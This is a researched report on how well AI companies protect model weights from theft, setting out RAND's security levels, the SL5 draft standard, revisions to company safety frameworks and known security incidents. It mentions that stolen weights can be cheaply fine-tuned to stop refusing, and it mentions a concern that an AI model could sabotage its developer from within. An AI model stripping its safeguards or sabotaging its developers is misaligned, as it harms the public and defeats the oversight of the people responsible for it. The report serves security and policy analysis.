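# Can AI companies secure their models to the levels their safety frameworks promise?

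## RAND's security levels and what reaching the top ones would take

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish safety frameworks, which are policies that require stronger protections for more dangerous models. The companies promise to have specific protections in place if a model reaches a capability threshold, meaning a stated level of dangerous ability, such as the ability to give real help in making a biological weapon. Some of these protections limit what the model will do for its users. Others are meant to prevent theft of the model itself, mainly the file of model weights.

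Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. The largest models probably have a trillion or more of them, and they are the product of the computing power, data and research used in training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American nonprofit research organization RAND, cited a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. Running such a model cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). Someone who stole the weights would avoid the training cost and pay only to run the model. Sella Nevo, who led the study, put the saving at hundreds of millions of dollars or more in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*.

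Theft also removes the company's safeguards. While customers reach a model through the company's servers, the company can watch for misuse, close accounts and fix weaknesses. It can do none of this for a copy that someone else runs. The copy will still refuse dangerous requests, as the company trained it to, but the new owner can train it to stop refusing. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI misuse, did this with Llama 2, whose weights Meta had released. This cost a few hundred dollars, according to Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024).

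### Five attackers, five levels

A promise to protect model weights means little unless it specifies which attackers it covers. The usual terms for doing this come from a RAND study. RAND's team interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, and compiled a list of 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights. The team found real cases of most of these. It included a few others because experts either vouched for attacks that states keep secret or judged an AI-specific attack likely. The attacks range from exploiting outdated software to bribery, extortion and armed break-ins. Some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

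The experts then rated how feasible each attack was for five classes of attacker, and the team assigned each defense to the lowest level at which the corresponding attack became feasible. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, kept the same classes, which RAND calls operational capacities (OC), for a later RAND study:

| Attacker class | Roughly comparable to | Time | Budget up to | Matching level |
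|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited security expertise | Days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One broadly capable hacker | Weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer means but real access | Months | $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations of leading state agencies | 100 specialists with state resources | A year | $10 million | SL4 |
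| OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | SL5 |

SL3 is the first of RAND's levels to cover insiders, whom RAND counts among the biggest risks to a system at SL2. At SL3 a company must also withstand criminal hacking groups and industrial spies. Staff may access the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, more than one person must approve sensitive access, and an intruder must get through two independent layers of security to reach the weights. An employee planted or recruited by a foreign intelligence service is harder to defend against, because the operation has a state's resources.

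SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state agencies, the kind that the top cyber powers can mount more than 100 times a year. These agencies hold stocks of zero-days, software flaws unknown to those who could fix them, so a defender has to assume that any single barrier will sometimes fail. RAND therefore calls for four independent layers of defense. It also calls for hardware that limits how fast data can leave the weight storage, and for confidential computing, in which the chip keeps the weights encrypted until the calculation so someone who controls the host machine cannot read them.

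SL5 assumes another hundredfold increase in the attacker's budget. Except in production use, the weights must be kept on a network with no outside connection. The company must build its own software and hardware or buy them from an extremely reliable source, and the number of layers rises to eight. Even with these measures, RAND says only that a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of its attackers, whereas one at the lower levels "can likely thwart" them. In 2024 RAND said that no one could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

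RAND's security levels rest on expert judgment, and the experts agreed less about the higher levels. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed over details of SL3. On the upper levels, some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Companies can therefore cite a fairly settled list of measures to support a claim of SL3, but not of SL5. RAND describes the levels as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

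### Limiting outgoing data

An illustrative example shows how much the cap on outgoing data slows theft. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Over a link that carries 10 megabytes a second, roughly the speed of a good home connection, an intruder could copy it in about 2.3 days. If hardware limits the link to 1 megabit a second, the same copy takes about 185 days. The cap's great attraction is that it works even if the intruder controls every computer behind it and nobody has noticed.

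Half a year is still a short time for an OC5 attacker, who has years. To guard against one, a company would need a tighter cap (a tenth of a megabit per second stretches the copy to about five years) or a good chance of catching the leak in progress. Tighter caps also restrict ordinary use more, and how much that matters seems to depend largely on how many people the model has to serve. A link of one megabit per second carries about 125,000 characters of text each second, which is probably ample for a research team, but if the same link had to serve a billion people, each would get about eleven characters a day. RAND's experts argued heatedly over bandwidth caps, with some calling them incredibly useful and others both ineffective and ruinous to legitimate work.

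All of this relies on the weights file being enormous. A training method can fit into a few lines of pseudocode, and a description of ten thousand characters passes through the 1-megabit link in under a tenth of a second. People can also memorize it. Participants in a workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said that some of the field's most important ideas could escape through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The researchers propose compartmentalization, or dividing the knowledge so that no single employee holds a complete set. At the highest level, that implies banning remote work on the protected methods, restricting travel and even housing employees on site. A stolen method is worth less than stolen weights, since the thief still needs chips, data and engineers to use it. But a state that has those can apply the method to every model it trains afterward, so perfect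 weight security would not by itself preserve a company's lead.

### What the top level would take

The most detailed plan for SL5 is a first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It sets out 43 controls and covers only measures with long lead times. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data center operators. The task force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to.

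Any system with network access to the weights must sit in a windowless, radio-shielded space that follows the US intelligence community's rules for secret facilities, with interlocking doors at the entrances and at least two people with security clearances present at all times. A company cannot easily convert an ordinary data center into such a space. The hardware takes even longer, because chip makers have to design the required security features in before manufacture. The AI chips must block the host computer from accessing their memory and encrypt the data they send one another. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the host's processor for part of this work, and that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks.

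Staffing may be the weakest part of the draft. It sorts employees into five tiers with progressively deeper vetting, but acknowledges that a private firm cannot investigate people the way a government can. It leaves open whether companies will need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal authority. It also lets a company's own security chief certify the company's buildings, and lists whether this gives meaningful assurance as an open question.

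Published estimates of the time required are close. In February 2024, Ladish said RAND had suggested that the research and development could take up to five years. Thiergart (2025), in the May talk *Security*, aimed for three years, with most of the infrastructure work done in one to two, and judged the field about three years late. Both estimates point to 2028 or 2029, but they come from a small circle of people who read and consult one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The timing is also a concern because the draft standard's main use case is a company close to automating AI research, and the standard cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028.

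A newer RAND study, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026), is more hopeful about one part of the problem: it says builders could construct SL5 facilities today with proven technologies, provided the facilities only run models that have finished training. They would have limited connectivity, fixed software and tight physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but the engineering still has to be done, and the study urges detailed design and prototyping.

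RAND's 2024 judgment that SL5 was "not possible" therefore now applies to fewer uses of a model. Running a finished model for a few trusted users at SL5 looks feasible. Training a model at SL5 is less certain, because the draft standard requires large transfers between protected sites to travel on encrypted physical media, which could rule out training spread across several data centers. Selling access to the public is harder still, because the draft forbids any outside connection to the protected network. A company that followed the draft could use its most dangerous model internally but could not offer it as an online product.

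### The dispute over feasibility

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in "Lock Down the Labs" (2024) that private companies cannot withstand the full espionage effort of a state such as China without their own government's help. The measures he considered necessary included data centers cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases, severe vetting of staff, and test attacks by the National Security Agency. Ladish reaches a similar conclusion and adds that only a state can test a company's defenses realistically, because the testers a company hires to attack it are not allowed to plant spies or break into suppliers as a state would. Ladish also argues that governments are poor guardians by themselves, citing the 22 million personnel records that Chinese hackers took from the US government.

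In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, answers those who think that no one can protect AI systems from sophisticated states, or that protection would slow research too much to be worth it. Brundage grants most of their premises. Attackers need to succeed only once, and Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment plant, reportedly cost around a billion dollars. But Brundage suggests giving up on most training secrets and guarding the weights of the few models that matter most. Weights are easier to protect because they are bulky and almost nobody who uses a model, including most researchers at the company, has to handle the file directly.

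Brundage's best example is the private keys that secure internet commerce, which stay safe while billions of people depend on them. The comparison makes securing AI look somewhat easier than it is, because such a key can sit in a small sealed device that performs a few fixed operations, whereas a large model's weights are spread across many chips running complicated software that engineers keep changing. RAND recommended in 2024 that someone develop a comparable sealed device for AI, which shows that the idea is serious but also that no such device existed then. Brundage's position is closer to Aschenbrenner's than the titles of their pieces suggest. He too wants government leadership and public money for the research, and he too expects companies left to themselves to fall short.

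A harsher objection, raised in online forums, is that no measures can protect a file in constant use from a top state effort for years, and that companies would refuse the strictest measures anyway. Some of RAND's own experts believed the first claim. Public evidence can hardly settle that claim, because the most capable attackers seldom get caught, and several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-tier state operations they knew of had never become public. But protection for years against such an effort is a very high standard. Brundage's goal is to make stealing a model much more expensive than building one, and a defense that holds for a year may be enough if the model is out of date by then.

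The second half of the objection, that companies would refuse, is stronger. Isolation and restricted access slow research. Thiergart warns that strict compartments would reduce productivity too much to be practical, that government clearances take too long for the industry, and that many key engineers are not US citizens. A company that accepts these measures alone falls behind rivals that do not, and its researchers can leave for a competitor. Much of the harm from a theft falls on the public, and Brundage notes that the company may face no consequences if no one discovers the breach.

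The estimates behind this argument are rough. Ladish guesses that SL5 would consume about a third of an AI company's budget, but says this is not a calibrated estimate. Brundage's figure of a 50 percent slowdown is a hypothetical. The burden could also shrink through shared research or through designs like the draft standard's, which lets experiments run outside the most restricted area. Still, the argument only requires a burden large enough to matter between close competitors, and none of the experts cited here doubts that SL5 would impose one. Ladish, who put most companies between SL2 and SL3 in early 2024, thinks commercial self-interest might get them to SL3 and a few to SL4. To go further, a company would probably need a rule that also binds its rivals or a government that shares the expense, because it would be paying mainly for other people's safety.

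## What the companies' frameworks promise on security, and how the wording has changed

If security beyond SL3 is too costly for one company to provide alone, companies are likely to weaken their promises of it first. Until February 2026, Anthropic's framework required protection against state-level thieves for any model that could dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic now only recommends that protection, both for itself and for every other developer. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made their safeguards conditional on their rivals' conduct a year earlier.

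### Whom Anthropic's standard was meant to stop

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Its ASL-3 Security Standard applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets the aim of being "highly protected" against most attempts to steal the weights. It covers attacks by hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, the company's own employees, and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques.

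Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes state programs that specifically target the company, as well as about ten non-state groups with state-level backing and the skill to develop new attacks that exploit zero-days. Anthropic therefore never promised that ASL-3 would stop a determined state. It justified the exclusions by saying that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully add to the harm these attackers can do.

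The list of attackers dates from version 2.0 (October 2024), which also replaced detailed security controls with general aims. For ASL-3 this was mostly a clarification, though a company can more easily claim to have met a general aim than a checklist. The same version lowered the promise for ASL-2, the tier below, which no longer covered distillation (training another model on a model's outputs) because Anthropic judged that models in that tier had not reached harmful capabilities. Version 2.1 (March 2025) clarified which capabilities would require more than ASL-3. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for each level by the time the company built models at the level below.

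### The insider exclusion

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic announced its first use of ASL-3 protections. Earlier text had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." The new version excluded every insider working for a state and every "sophisticated insider," which Anthropic defined as someone who has access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Despite the name, the definition depends on access rather than skill, so it includes an ordinary engineer who can request an hour on one of those systems.

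Anthropic (2026) describes this in its revision log as a minor revision that amends a footnote. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, objected on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, that Anthropic had quietly weakened the requirement at the last minute in order to meet it. He wrote that outsiders could not tell how many employees the exclusion covered, and that it might be a large share of the technical staff. He also doubted that a company could protect against criminal hackers without protecting against its own employees, since hackers commonly break in by taking over an employee's account.

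Anthropic explains the exclusion in its changelog. It says the weapons threat at this level comes from many people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) than from theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. With models that can do a junior researcher's work, Anthropic worries that the AI might sabotage the company from within, which requires no theft. Greenblatt replied that someone might steal a model for its commercial value and let it spread, and that a less careful developer could use a stolen model to speed up its own research.

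Greenblatt has the stronger argument, at least on whether the change was minor, because the promise stopped covering the people best placed to take the weights. The change did not necessarily make the weights less safe, since Anthropic could keep every control it had. But Anthropic's plans for ASL-3, published in 2024, included a program against insider threats and replacing standing access to the weights with temporary access that a colleague must approve. Under version 2.2, the standard no longer covers the people who can request that temporary access.

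Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, keeps the same definition but gives a different reason for excluding sophisticated insiders and the most capable states. It says that stopping them would take more investment in security than the company has made so far. In May 2025 Anthropic had said the danger did not warrant the protection. Both reasons may be true, but the later one is consistent with Greenblatt's suspicion that Anthropic set the standard to match what it could do.

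The narrowed ASL-3 standard now promises security between RAND's SL2 and SL3. It matches SL3 on criminal gangs and industrial spies, but SL3 also covers insiders with real access, who are almost exactly the people Anthropic left out. Anthropic does not claim that the standard meets SL3. Version 2.2 lists RAND's study only among the guidance that the company will follow "where appropriate."

### Whether the standard covers cloud providers

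Anthropic runs its models partly on other companies' computers. The February report lists Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services among the places where customers can use Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued in a post there that this arrangement probably broke Anthropic's own policy. He reasoned that a company's weights can be no safer than the computers that hold them, and that some people at the cloud providers could reach those computers. The policy promises protection against corporate espionage teams, so he argued that it must cover such teams at Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and he thought Anthropic probably couldn't stop them.

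The reply was that this threat is out of scope, because provider staff who can reach the machines are insiders with access to systems that process weights. Version 2.2 allows this reading, since it never specifies whose employee an insider must be. Two other passages support Habryka. The list of covered attackers includes corporate espionage teams, with no exception for business partners, and a separate clause requires Anthropic to document how its models will meet the standard even in a partner's environment. That clause would do little if the standard excluded the partner's own staff.

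Forum commenters also disagreed about how many people the exclusion covers. Some estimated 50 to 100 and others 2,000 to 3,000, and Anthropic's changelog gives no figure. The number matters because Anthropic defends the exclusion partly by citing the "relatively small number" of employees who might be capable of theft. That phrase describes 100 people fairly well, but 3,000 would give a foreign intelligence service or a criminal gang many more people to bribe, threaten or hack.

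The breach is unproven because it depends on how each provider restricts its staff. The policy calls for Anthropic to document those arrangements but doesn't require it to publish the details. Confidential computing would largely resolve the question, but it is part of SL4, a security level Anthropic has never claimed to meet.

### Version 3.0 and the higher tiers

The larger retreat came on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For theft of the weights, the two versions compare as follows:

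| Model's capability | Required by version 2.2 | Anthropic's own plan in 3.0 | Recommended to the industry in 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 | Maintain or improve ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Helps expert teams make new and far deadlier ones | ASL-4 expected | At least ASL-3, applied to more uses | Roughly SL4 |
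| Dramatically accelerates AI research | At least ASL-4 | Research projects on extreme security; close monitoring of internal AI development | Roughly SL4, plus protection against insiders with the highest access |

The change in the first row leaves Anthropic's promise as strong as before and stronger than what it asks of others. The changes in the second and third rows weaken it. ASL-4 security was meant to stop state-level theft. Anthropic had never specified the controls, but version 2.2 made this security a condition and described the required safeguards as achievable with enough investment and planning. Version 3.0 has no ASL-4. Anthropic now considers lists of controls for future models too rigid and asks instead for a "strong argument" that a model is safe. It also wants the industry to guard against insiders, including a company's chief executive, but its own ASL-3 standard does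 not cover any engineer with access.

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. Anthropic argues that if one company pauses development to build defenses while the others continue, the least careful developers will determine the pace of development, and the company that paused will lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

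In the blog post *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research institute, give their own views of the change, not the institute's. A second reason for the change, they write, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very burdensome duties or even a pause. Their view of the change was rather negative at first but became more positive. They welcome the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must assess its overall level of risk every three to six months, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a commitment the company would not keep. They worry that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work, that it has become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their promises without offering anything in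 return.

They defend the change partly by arguing that the old promise was weaker than it looked. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2.0 on, a footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed one of the thresholds without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate. The promise was therefore already conditional, but Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards it could relax if rivals were careless, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will add to them if it has a clear lead or its rivals do the same.

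The new terms set demanding conditions for a delay. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will also delay to match its competitors' safety, but only if it has strong evidence that every competitor at the same level has contained the risk. A single competitor that has such a model and has not contained the risk therefore releases Anthropic from both commitments. Anthropic also commits to a significant effort to match any better safeguard a competitor introduces at similar cost, but not to delay its model until it has done so.

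The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remain, because Anthropic promises to make a good argument and also decides what counts as one. This criticism is fair for the higher tiers but too harsh for the promise to maintain ASL-3, because outsiders can partly check that promise against the controls Anthropic describes.

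### After version 3.0

Four further revisions have not changed the weight-security promises. Version 3.1 (April 2026) clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it, but added no duty to do so. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, still only recommends SL4. The revisions did change the thresholds. Under version 3.0, a model met the threshold for new weapons if it could significantly help an expert team. Since version 3.3, it must be able to stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic says the new wording tracks the threat better, but the threshold also looks harder to meet.

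Anthropic now sets out its concrete security goals in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as public goals and not hard commitments. The broadest is to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) moved the first deadline for its research on extreme security from May to the end of September so that its staff could work on that list first. It also doubted that isolated networks, an SL5 measure, were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its researchers. It judged the research goal "broadly achieved," although it had not given physical security the same attention.

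On 10 November 2026, nine months after withdrawing its promise of state-proof security, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for the acceleration of AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases the finding on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on what current models have done. Version 2.2 also counted projected progress, and crossing its version of the threshold would have triggered the ASL-4 requirement. The definitions differ, so Anthropic might not have crossed the old threshold at the same moment, but the withdrawn promise would have taken effect at roughly this point.

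Anthropic can still choose to hold a model back. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), the company announced on 30 November that it would delay the model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorized hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be longer if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January.

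### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has two capability levels. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must protect it with security controls that meet a High standard. A Critical model could create new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that are good enough. This promise is firmer than any commitment to stop that remains in Anthropic's policy, but OpenAI decides what is good enough. The framework describes types of security control but doesn't adopt RAND's security levels.

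The 2025 revision also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. That last condition is stricter than Anthropic's old footnote, which set no minimum. Coggins and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper that the framework does not guarantee any safety practice, in part because it lets OpenAI's chief executive approve the release of dangerous systems.

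Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale most directly. The first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, described tiers of security without assigning them to capabilities. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, called that version weak and unambitious. The February 2025 version assigned levels, from about SL2 for models that help with biological weapons to about SL4 for models that could automate AI research. It was much clearer but still not binding, because Google DeepMind presented the levels as recommendations for the whole field and said that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did. Anthropic took much the same position a year later.

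In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta said that for a model at its highest risk level, it would stop development, restrict access to a few experts and protect the model from theft as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable." This limit, which does not mention Meta's rivals, is absent from the wording for the level below, so Meta has the most leeway over the models whose theft would do the most damage.

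In its August 2025 framework, xAI describes its security as sufficient to keep a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. Stein-Perlman called this claim implausible. The claim does not cover state attackers, and it appears to describe existing defenses, with no promise of stronger security for more dangerous models.

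## How secure the companies are: reviews, staff testimony and incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic can probably keep out most criminal hackers, but not a capable state that targets them. The best evidence comes from security assessments that the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 and from Anthropic's own disclosures. The two sources largely agree. Former employees describe worse problems, but their accounts are older. Intruders and departing staff have obtained messages, code and design documents. No theft of a frontier model's weights appears to be publicly known, but that is only weak evidence that none has happened.

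### The ratings reported in December 2026

Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below security level 3 (SL3), according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). A company at SL3 should stop criminal groups but not skilled hackers working for a government. Reuters could not independently verify the Financial Times report.

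Brianna Rosen, who once served on the White House National Security Council and has examined how both companies protect themselves, was slightly harsher, telling the newspaper on the record that neither company was "even fully at Rand SL-3." She acknowledged that remedies such as isolating systems and restricting staff access could slow the companies' work. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who had led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, saw a mismatch between the risks the companies describe and what they spend on security. She said they "could do a lot more and should frankly be required to" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

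Anthropic disputed the description of the assessments, saying that RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems. This limits the assessments, because an outside reviewer can't check whether a control works on every machine or whether engineers have found a way around it. But RAND may have missed weaknesses as well as defenses, so a rating could be too high or too low. Anthropic's reply also doesn't change the main conclusion, since the company itself says that its protections do not cover state attackers with advanced techniques.

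The rating is therefore plausible but imprecise. The newsletter post *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. In early 2024, Jeffrey Ladish estimated that they were between SL2 and SL3, so if all these judgments are right, the companies have risen by at most one level in almost three years. The judgments may not be independent, though, because people who assess AI security tend to draw on the same few sources.

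Whether a company is at SL3 or just under it matters most for stopping criminals and insiders, and much less for stopping a state. The attackers that SL4 is meant to stop have about ten times the budget and staff of those SL3 is meant to stop, as well as a government's intelligence and legal powers.

### What Anthropic discloses

Anthropic has published details of its weight security since it first used its ASL-3 protections, for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company said it had not established whether the model needed them and was using them as a precaution. It expected its first implementation to be imperfect. In the accompanying announcement, it reported more than 100 security controls and called the limits on outgoing data "preliminary."

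The number of controls reveals little about how well they work together. Anthropic gave more useful detail in its February 2026 Risk Report, where it named ten of them:

| Purpose | Controls |
|---|---|
| Make stolen passwords and credentials less useful | Hardware security keys; approval of individual devices; hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts; rejection of sensitive operations from unapproved network locations |
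| Keep an intruder from spreading | Only approved software on employees' devices; separation of more and less sensitive networks |
| Make copying the weights harder or easier to notice | A second employee's approval for access; limits on outgoing data; a ban on storing weights outside protected locations; central monitoring for suspicious activity |

Most of the controls in the first two rows work best against outsiders. An engineer with a legitimate account, an approved laptop and a desk inside the company already passes nearly all the checks in the first row. Anthropic relies mainly on the controls in the last row to stop such a person, and the effectiveness of the two-person rule depends on the colleague who approves the request. This fits with the narrowed ASL-3 standard, which excludes such insiders from the threats it covers.

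The limits on outgoing data could be the strongest of the ten, but Anthropic does not publish them, so outsiders can't calculate whether copying a model would take days or years. The company claims only that the limits make a large theft slower and easier to detect.

Anthropic also said it had tried to align its program with widely used standards, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. Audits against these standards can help show that a company manages security systematically and follows its own procedures, but they do not test whether it could withstand a foreign intelligence service.

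The second Risk Report, in August 2026, repeated the same ten controls. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company attached caveats to six of them but redacted the caveats and didn't identify the six. The redaction is reasonable, since the details could help a thief, but readers can't tell whether the two-person rule, for example, applies to every copy of the weights or has large exceptions.

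Anthropic again said that its protections do not cover sophisticated insiders or states using new chains of zero-days. It added that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the higher standard of stopping them, although it is investing heavily to do so. The admission about its own security is strong evidence, because a company about to sell shares to the public had little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. Its claim about rivals deserves less weight, because Anthropic presumably cannot inspect their systems and because the claim makes its own shortfall look normal.

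Anthropic expects protecting its models to become harder. It keeps adding computing capacity from several providers whose security is uneven, which gives attackers more places to try. AI is also improving attackers' abilities faster than defenders can respond. As Anthropic blocks other ways of extracting its models' abilities, stealing the weights becomes more attractive. These are reasons to doubt that holding security at SL3 would keep the risk constant.

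*Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the August report, credits Anthropic with revealing alarming facts it did not have to disclose, but notes that this assumes the company has not silently left out the worst ones. That assumption is hard for outsiders to test. Still, the disclosures are useful because they put an upper limit on how good Anthropic's security can be.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

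OpenAI has described similar protections, including restricted access, limits on outgoing connections, monitoring and a program against insider threats. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had tightened its security over fears of foreign spying. It said OpenAI had divided sensitive projects so that fewer employees knew about each one, kept some technology on offline computers, and blocked internet connections unless staff had approved them. These are among the measures RAND associates with better protection. The Financial Times did not establish how much of OpenAI's research they covered or whether they worked.

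Google DeepMind's safety framework ties its recommendations to RAND's security levels, but recommending SL4 for a future model is not evidence that the company has reached that level. Google has defended itself against state hackers for many years and designs much of its own hardware, which probably gives it an advantage over younger companies. The ratings reported in December covered only OpenAI and Anthropic, so they can't be used to check this.

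### What former employees and other staff have said

The most specific public account of weak access controls came from William Saunders, who worked at OpenAI for three years and left in early 2024. He told a US Senate subcommittee that September that the company had long periods when vulnerabilities would have let him, or hundreds of other engineers, bypass its access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. If he was right, OpenAI did not then meet SL3, which requires protection against insiders. His account is first-hand but covers only the period before he left.

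Leopold Aschenbrenner made a less detailed accusation. He said that in 2023 he wrote an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" against theft by foreign actors, and that he shared it with some board members after a major security incident. He said the company's human resources staff then gave him a formal warning. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner said that the supposed leak was a planning document he had shared with outside researchers for comment, and that the company told him the memo was one reason it fired him rather than warning him again.

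OpenAI said that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and it disagreed with his description of its security. It also said it had dealt with the incident and told its board about it before he joined, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that the incident followed his memo. The dispute is relevant to whether OpenAI's employees could raise security problems safely, but it is little evidence of how vulnerable the weights were, because nobody has published the memo.

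Gladstone AI, a small American firm that advises on AI risk, spoke with more than 200 people, including government officials, outside experts and staff at the leading companies, for a report commissioned by the US State Department and published in March 2024. Many of the companies' technical staff said privately that their own company's security was inadequate against a sustained campaign by a sophisticated attacker. Because they spoke anonymously, readers can't tell how many worked on security or how many came from each company. People with worries may also have been more willing to talk.

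Gladstone's follow-up in April 2025 included claims by former OpenAI researchers that the company had left known weaknesses unfixed for months. OpenAI replied that the claims appeared outdated, and it may have been right. Most of this testimony describes conditions in 2023 and early 2024, before the changes reported in July 2025 and before OpenAI judged that any of its models needed its framework's High security standard. The testimony is good evidence that serious gaps existed at a company already training some of the world's best models, but it cannot show that the same gaps remain.

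### Intrusions and stolen files

In July 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, reached an internal OpenAI code repository in under 72 hours. The three researchers used Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026) notes that they were taking part in a program that rewards people for finding and reporting flaws. The published accounts do not report any access to model weights.

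Three people working for three days put in less than nine days of work, which in RAND's scheme is closer to the single capable hacker of OC2 than to the ten professionals of OC3, who have months. This does not put OpenAI below SL3, because the rating concerns the model weights, and the code repository may have been outside the defenses around them. But it suggests that RAND's classes, which describe attackers partly by headcount and time, now understate what a small team can do with a good AI model. A company that built its defenses to stop OC3 in 2024 may face attackers of similar ability who cost far less.

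Red-teamers, who attack systems to test them, also got into Anthropic's account on the workplace messaging service Slack, using flaws in other companies' software. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, calls this the scariest hack of the period and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both do much of their work on Slack. He mentions no theft of weights, but messages can still be valuable because they may reveal how a company trains its models or which employees can approve access.

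The New York Times reported in July 2024 that an intruder had got into an internal OpenAI forum in early 2023 and taken details about the design of the company's technology. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. OpenAI told its employees and board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, reasoning that the intruder had taken no customer or partner data and appeared to be a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

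Departing employees have taken files too. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, began copying confidential documents in May 2022 while he was pursuing ventures with Chinese technology companies. The documents covered Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer, not model weights. Google discovered this copying only at the end of December 2023, about nineteen months after it began. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

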